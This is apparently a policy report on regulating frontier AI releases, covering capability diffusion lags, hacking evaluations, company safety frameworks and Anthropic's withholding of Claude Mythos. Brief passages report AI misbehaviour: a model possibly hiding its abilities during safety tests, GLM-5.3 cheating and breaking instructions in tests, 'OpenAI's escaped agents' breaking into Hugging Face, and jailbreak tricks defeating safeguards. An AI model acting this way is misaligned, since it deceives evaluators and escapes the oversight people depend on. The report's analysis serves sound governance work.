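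If Amodei's later comparison comes true, approval at release would be too late. The Centre for Future Generations argues that it is already too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its developer seeks approval, and an advanced model might recognise a safety test and hide what it can do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes requiring safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems before developers build them, capping the computing power anyone may use for AI, and making developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. These measures address theft and internal use much better than a release rule does, but regulators would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

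### Research on dangerous pathogens

A closer parallel to AI release is the decision biologists have faced about whether to publish knowledge that could help someone start a pandemic. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. Three months later the board reversed its advice, partly because officials had found no practical way to send the details only to scientists who needed them, and both papers appeared in 2012. Unlike the journals, an AI developer can limit access by hosting the model for approved users.

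Other checks come earlier. US laboratories must register to hold pathogens on an official list, their staff undergo security checks, and funders and expert committees review risky experiments. The reviewers rely heavily on judgment, because nobody can ethically test whether a modified virus would spread among people. Scientists and funders have also paused work that especially worried them. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines two years later. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and President Trump ordered new restrictions in 2025.

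It is hard to say how well this has worked. Parson counts the DNA case as a possible success, since the feared disaster never happened. But he adds that experts knew very little, so their risk assessment may have been closer to a ritual, and humanity may just have been lucky. Scientists still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory.

Parson says control is relatively easy because public agencies pay for much of the research and the scientists form a small community whose members know one another. Frontier AI developers also form a fairly small community, but private investors pay for their work and expect a return. A government can't stop the developers by withholding a grant, so it would need a law.

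### Export controls on encryption

The United States once tried to license software much as some people now propose to license AI, and largely gave up. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a weapon. Companies needed a State Department licence to export it, and the National Security Agency advised on which products were safe to export. Officials had a simple measure to check, the length of the key, and they generally approved mass-market products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values.

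A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which soon became too few to keep it secure. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying the possibilities on borrowed computers. Strong encryption was also spreading abroad despite the export rules. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and it quickly reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Meanwhile MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. In 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption products after a technical review.

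The controls probably delayed the worldwide use of strong encryption by some years. This helped US intelligence agencies but left ordinary users less secure. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that attackers could make many websites use the old weak keys because the software still supported them.

This is the most discouraging precedent for rules on published weights, which people can copy as easily as they copied PGP. It also shows how a fixed technical threshold can fail. *Certified Safe* would use training computation to decide which models need review, but it notes that more efficient methods could undermine this approach. For example, it cites Mistral-7B, a late-2023 model that beat the best model of 2021 on a standard test with one-fortieth as many parameters.

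The comparison with encryption is less discouraging for hosted frontier models. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while training a frontier model takes a huge data centre. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, so weakening it hurt defenders most. Hacking ability helps both attackers and defenders, so restricting it may do some good if defenders get it first.

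### Reviewing models at the speed of AI

Approval systems for products such as aircraft and medicines developed around technologies that change slowly. Amodei says a drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process. By his account, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies in four years.

Most of the time in drug approval is spent on trials, which can follow patients for years. Testing an AI model doesn't require that wait, so a review could be far shorter, perhaps 30 days. The FDA already uses that period before human trials, which a company may begin 30 days after applying unless the agency objects.

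Even 30 days is long by the standards of the industry. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, described a model that was Google's fourth in seven weeks, or one about every 12 days. At that rate, Google would release many more models while a regulator was still considering the first:

| Length of review | Google models released meanwhile |
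|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 or 3 |
| 6 to 10 months, like the FDA's final review | 15 to 25 |
| 7 to 8 years, like the whole process for a drug | About 210 to 240 |

A single team that spent 30 days on each model would need 120 days to review the four models Google released in 49 days. Several teams working in parallel could keep up, with two or three Google models under review at any time, or about 12 models in total if five developers released at the same pace. Each model would reach the public a month later, but releases could still come 12 days apart. A 30-day review is feasible if the regulator can hire enough skilled people, but with a review as long as the FDA's, it would be judging models that their developers had already replaced.

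The regulator could also save work by fully reviewing only models that are clearly more capable than those it has already approved. Many releases are cheaper or slightly altered versions of earlier models, and Artificial Analysis ranked Google's fourth model only third overall. Aviation has a similar shortcut, which lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft by examining mainly what has changed. Boeing used it to certify the 737 MAX by amending a certificate from 1967, and the FAA did not properly examine the change that went on to kill people. An AI regulator that used the shortcut would need its own tests to decide which changes were minor, and would have to count a new harness as a change even when the weights stayed the same.

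## How soon do others gain the same capability?

Withholding a model protects people only until someone else offers the same capability. The diffusion lag is the time between when one developer reaches a capability and when it becomes widely available from others. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, depending on the capability and the estimation method.

### How capabilities spread

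The quickest way for a capability to spread in 2026 was for a rival developer to build it too. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted because of the model's skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos finished in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, and no model before Mythos had finished. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so the two companies must have been working towards the same ability at the same time, and neither could have kept it from spreading by holding back alone.

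Developers of open-weight models usually gain a capability later, but nobody can withdraw the models they publish. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos can. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

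A developer can catch up faster by training its model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, though this may not work equally well for every skill. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, did well on standard tests but poorly at advanced attacks, and the news site The Decoder suggests distillation as one reason. Anthropic's filters block questions about such attacks, so a training set collected from Claude would contain few answers to them. This explanation is a guess about how Moonshot trained the model, but if it is right, the filters that hinder attackers on a hosted model also slow down developers trying to copy it.

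People can also get more out of an existing model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two ways to do this. One is to use more computing on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). The other is to build a better harness, such as Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Building a good harness takes skill, but once the method is known, anyone can copy it.

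Theft eliminates the lag, because a thief who copies the weights has the model itself. People with authorized access can also leak the weights. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online.

### How long the lag is

The latest general estimate is from December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag was longer for other leading open-weight models: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175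 for Amazon's Ergo.

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

To smooth out such ups and downs, the research group Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient toward open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model's score itself to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

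Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch finds a similar pattern and thinks developers of open models may tune them more to the public tests.

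Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half. Epoch's average was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025, then rose slightly to four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete.

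None of these methods can count models that developers have kept private. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This omission matters for release rules because they would keep more models private for longer. Others probably lag further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale, and nobody outside the companies can measure that larger lag.

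### The lag in hacking ability

Models with similar general scores can differ widely in one dangerous skill. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it scored 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on long attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the long attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months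 for open models released from January to September 2025.

UK AISI is less confident in its result for long attacks because it has only a few simulated networks. These networks also have no human defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Later results are similar. Barry's October analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a combined hacking score. There is some reason to be cautious about GLM-5.3's scores, since *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared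 the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The best US models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. On the 32-step company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

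The testers had switched off safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, which an ordinary criminal can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may be more useful to such a person even though it is the weaker model.

### Matching Mythos with cheaper models

Schneier argued in June that better harnesses were already bringing cheaper models up to the level of Mythos. If so, restricting Mythos achieved very little. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos describes a related argument from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5's test results are good evidence that Anthropic's lead was short. But they don't show that a cheap model with a clever harness can do the same, because GPT-5.5 is also a large developer's frontier model, with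 its own safeguards.

UK AISI's July tests are more relevant to that claim. A long run on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude, but repeated attempts are useful only if the model sometimes succeeds. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32, and DeepSeek did worse. The institute could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. A better harness is more likely to help if they lost track of the plan.

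The most worrying experiment used GLM-5.3 against the Firefox browser. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the repaired code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the model study published repairs, work out what had been wrong, and write an attack on browsers that did not have the update yet. It succeeded against six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user who merely loaded the attacker's web page could lose files and saved passwords.

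GLM-5.3 could use the published repair to work out where to look. Finding an unknown flaw in millions of lines of code, as Mythos had done, is much harder. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. Still, the experiment shows that helping defenders first has an awkward side effect, because attackers can use every published repair as a clue until users install it.

Together, these tests show that cheaper models can do parts of what Mythos does, particularly when someone has narrowed the search for them. They don't show that a harness can make an older open model as capable as Mythos. The open models that came closest, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were new, so their results are mainly evidence of how fast other developers can train a model like Mythos.

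### What a delay buys: an invented example

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that on 1 January a developer finishes a model that can find severe flaws in widely used software. Other developers will have an equally capable model, with few safeguards, eight months later. The first developer gives restricted access to the companies that maintain the software, and they need five months to fix the worst flaws and get the fixes onto people's machines.

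Restricted access prevents the attacks if the defenders' late start, if any, plus their repair time is shorter than the lag:

| What happens | Attackers get the capability | Defenders finish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders get access at once | Month 8 | Month 5 | 3 months to spare |
| Defenders get access 4 months late | Month 8 | Month 9 | 1 month of exposure |
| A rival publishes similar weights early | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months of exposure |
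| A thief copies the weights on the first day | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months of exposure |

A delay that is too short still has some value. If a rival publishes after two months, defenders working at a steady pace will have fixed two-fifths of the worst flaws. Because they may not finish in time, they should start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

The plan can also fail even if no one else catches up. If the companies publish their fixes in month 3 but users don't install them until month 5, attackers have two months to try the method that worked on Firefox, perhaps with a weaker model. If the developer finishes a better model in month 4, that model may find new flaws that nobody has begun to fix.

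UK AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, so a repair that takes five months could finish two months before others gain the same capability or one month after. A government that relies on restricted access should therefore plan for the shortest likely lag, because the next open model may arrive sooner than the average suggests. Some defences would take far longer than any of these lags. For example, designing, testing and stockpiling a vaccine against an engineered virus could take years.

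### Can release rules reach open weights?

A government can forbid developers in its own country to publish model weights, but it can do much less about weights published abroad. By Raschka's measure, the best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A US ban on publishing models as capable as Ergo would therefore do little to hinder an attacker who can download Kimi. The ban would be more useful if American open models were ahead, or if China adopted a similar rule.

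Mozilla reports that the US government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to adopt it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly leaves out open models.

Open weights have benefits besides the freedom to customise a model. UK AISI notes that they let organisations keep their data to themselves and rely on the model not to change or disappear, and let researchers do safety work that requires access to the weights. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, for which there is almost no commercial market. It does so under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

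Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agents broke into, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right, since a software company with its own security team is much better placed to use such a model than a hospital with old equipment.

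In defence of openness, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but without a sudden leap in danger. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered as dangerous as Mythos and which had caused little visible harm more than a month after its release.

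A wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he still largely holds his view but is nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He observes that the trouble has so far mostly affected organisations that run large digital services. More reports are not necessarily bad news, because each gives somebody a chance to fix the flaw.

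Lambert's comparison can't show what would have happened if attackers had received Mythos in April, when nobody had prepared. By the time GLM-5.3 came out in August, defenders with restricted access to Mythos had been finding flaws for about four months, and other companies had been warned. That head start may partly explain the mild aftermath. The two models may also not be equally dangerous. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was only as good at hacking as the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos.

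*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release instead of a ban on open weights. Developers could publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. Most small models would presumably meet that condition easily. The paper objects to treating all open-weight models as one category, since some of the most downloaded text models are about 400 times larger than others.

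Leaving release decisions to developers doesn't work well. One company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Licences offer weak protection because they are hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models although the licence forbade military use. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they retrain it for an ordinary task, and standard tests often miss the change.

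The case for conditions also has a gap. Özcan and colleagues concede that few studies have measured what open-weight models are worth to the economy, so a regulator would be weighing a poorly measured benefit against an uncertain risk. The regulator would also find it hard to specify what counts as evidence of safety. A developer of a hosted model can point to its filters and account checks, but a developer that publishes weights would have to show that the model stays below a capability threshold even after a skilled attacker has retrained it.

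Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start might be one way to pass such a test. This may achieve little against hacking, because much of what makes a model good at attacking software is probably ordinary skill at programming and carrying out long plans, which no developer wants to remove. It may work better in biology, if the dangerous part is a smaller and more separate body of facts.

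## What happened when companies decided for themselves?

When a developer holds back a dangerous model, everyone else gets at most a few months to prepare before other developers catch up. In early 2026, hardly any laws required developers to hold such models back. The leading companies relied on safety frameworks, documents they write themselves that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them.

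### From test results to a release decision

Safety frameworks grew out of if-then commitments, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment the next year, he described their basic form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep a copy of it.

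Applying such a commitment takes four steps:

1. The developer defines a capability threshold, such as the coaching ability in Karnofsky's example.
2. It tests the model. The ideal experiment, in which novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help, would be far too dangerous, so developers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably well below the threshold.
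3. If the model does well, the developer checks its protections, for example by having a team of experts try to get past them.
4. An executive or a committee decides whether to release the model, limit it or hold it back.

A model that passes the easier tests may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, with the developer adding protections when the model seems near the threshold rather than waiting for proof that it has crossed it. He also thought the approach could appeal to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect dangerous models soon would get protections soon, and the others would mostly just pay for some tests.

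Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It could release only models graded medium or lower with protections in place, and continue developing only those graded high or lower. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but decided case by case which protections each level needed. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to pausing when their protections weren't good enough, while Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause or take other precautions.

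### The frameworks in 2026

Anthropic's early frameworks committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide list if other developers don't.

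The policy has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **New weapons.** It can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop such weapons from scratch.
- **Sabotage.** People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly do damage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
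- **Automated research.** It can do the work of large teams of top researchers. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

None of the four covers hacking. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on releases. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.

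Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The AI commentator Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cautiously sides with Anthropic because it's better to be honest than to retain a commitment nobody will follow. That seems right, but it also means the earlier promise offered less protection than it appeared to.

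OpenAI simplified its framework in April 2025. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical capability could open up new ones. The main areas are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and management decides.

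*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Soon afterwards, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing. OpenAI has since released models under that name.

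Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025. It added a threshold for models that are good at manipulating people and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

AI News reported that OpenAI, too, may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two of the three leading companies have therefore made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do, so one careless release could loosen the rules at more than one company.

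The wording can also leave it unclear whether a company has kept its promises. *After Mythos*, a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an allegation about OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model reached the High rating for hacking under OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI released it without certain safeguards that critics thought the rating required. Outsiders can hardly settle such a dispute when the company that wrote the rule also interprets it.

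### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI measured how much twelve companies had committed to in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

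Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
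| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Blaming a young industry for failing to match aviation would be a little unfair, as the researchers acknowledge. The 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one AI company had already adopted each practice behind it. The gap was widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without solving new scientific problems.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already thought of. Frameworks typically committed the company only to "consider" pausing development, and often didn't make clear who could insist on a pause. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail.

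Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. A company might ignore a detailed framework, or be careful despite having a thin one. Two months later, Anthropic also replaced the framework that had scored 34%. But vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

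The best-known decision to hold a model back did not depend on a threshold. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in software that much of the world relies on, and had written working attacks for some of them. A few of the flaws were decades old and had been missed despite extensive human review. Within days, senior US financial officials called in the heads of major banks to discuss what the model meant for their security.

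According to ARI, Anthropic's chief science officer said the company had not specially trained Mythos to hack. Hacking was one of many abilities in which the model surpassed earlier ones. This made the announcement more worrying, because any developer improving its models in the usual way would probably develop the same ability.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of selling access. It gave the model to dozens of organisations that maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Large software companies are a sensible place to start, because one repair to a common operating system or browser can protect a great many people. But Anthropic chose the defenders itself, and everyone else had to wait for updates.

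Nothing in Anthropic's framework seems to have required this. The July version has no hacking threshold, and Anthropic didn't mention removing one in its notes on the April and May revisions. Five days before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could pause development whenever it chose, even if the policy didn't require it. The flexibility that critics disliked in the February rewrite therefore let the company be more careful than its written rules required, but it would also have let Anthropic sell Mythos to anyone.

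Sceptics accused Anthropic of self-promotion, since calling a product too dangerous to sell advertises its power. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion over GPT-2 in 2019. The evidence of danger was much stronger this time, because Mythos had done what no earlier model could in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model, though it gained the attention of some of the world's largest software buyers.

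The accusation is partly true because Anthropic does expect to benefit from a reputation for caution, but wanting the publicity doesn't make a company wrong about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice.

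It is harder to say whether withholding the model was necessary. OpenAI launched the similarly capable GPT-5.5 soon afterwards without causing a catastrophe. Anthropic might have managed a general release with strong safeguards in April. It did release Fable, its limited version of Mythos, in June, though US export controls later forced it to withdraw Fable. But in April Anthropic could not have known how well its safeguards would hold up against millions of users, and a mistake would have been hard to reverse.

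Glasswing also depended on how fast people could fix the flaws Mythos found. An AI model can search for flaws continuously, but the maintainers, the people responsible for the software, still have to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. Giving more defenders access to Mythos could therefore have led to more reports but no more fixes.

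Other developers were catching up. The open-weight models that came closest to Mythos were released in August (GLM-5.3) and November (Kimi K3.1 Pro). Glasswing gave defenders a real head start, but the many critical flaws reported that autumn suggest they still had much to repair when attackers could download comparable tools.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back again, this time at several stages. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for signs of abuse, were not good enough for more capable models. He gave no end date for this pause. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while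 it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

Amodei separately announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that he was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

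He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the six weeks will make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can still look for better training methods and run smaller experiments, so by January they may be able to train a better model than they could have in November.

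The estimate covers only one kind of benefit. Six weeks of security work could also make theft of the weights less likely, and a theft would immediately end any head start for defenders. The pause on general release is probably more important for release rules than the training delay, because it directly limits what outsiders can do with an existing model.

Some readers wondered whether the training delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked if Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks refining the results anyway. Another thought that lying so publicly would be too risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Outside evaluators may be a better safeguard. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture roughly the access its employees have, which could let them check the company's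 account. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models for research on improving AI capabilities.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's price proves little, and other news may have contributed to the rise, but it is some evidence against the idea that investors will always penalize a listed AI company for slowing down.

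### Restraint when rivals continue

When one company holds back a model, it delays attackers only until it ends the pause or a rival releases a comparable model, whichever comes first. If a company pauses for six weeks and its nearest rival is two weeks behind, attackers wait two weeks. The rival's safeguards also matter. A similarly capable model with safeguards went on sale 16 days after Mythos was restricted, and one with weak safeguards and downloadable weights was available after about four months.

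By this measure, one company's restraint helps mainly when that company is well ahead and defenders are ready to act. It does not bind whichever developer reaches the next dangerous capability first. ARI calls Anthropic's handling of Mythos responsible but warns against assuming that other developers will follow the precedent.

Amodei replies that restraint can change what rivals do. In what he calls the "Race to the Top," a company shows that a careful practice is workable, and competition for employees, customers and good press then pushes others to copy it. The history of safety frameworks gives him some support. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. However, the median score of 18% suggests that many companies copied the form of a framework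 without much of its content.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the added speed. Amodei believes a company can influence others most when it leads, but concedes that leading speeds up the whole field and that a company in second place still has some influence. These concessions weaken the case for staying in front at all costs, though a company that fell far behind would probably have little influence.

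Many employees of AI companies don't think the companies can solve this problem separately. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI research. The signatories chose to take part, so they may not represent their colleagues, but they know the competitive pressure firsthand.

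Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases and risky training, though he expects bitter arguments over individual models because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He thinks officials would make serious mistakes, but he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's safety against their own plans.

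## What happened when the US government stepped in?

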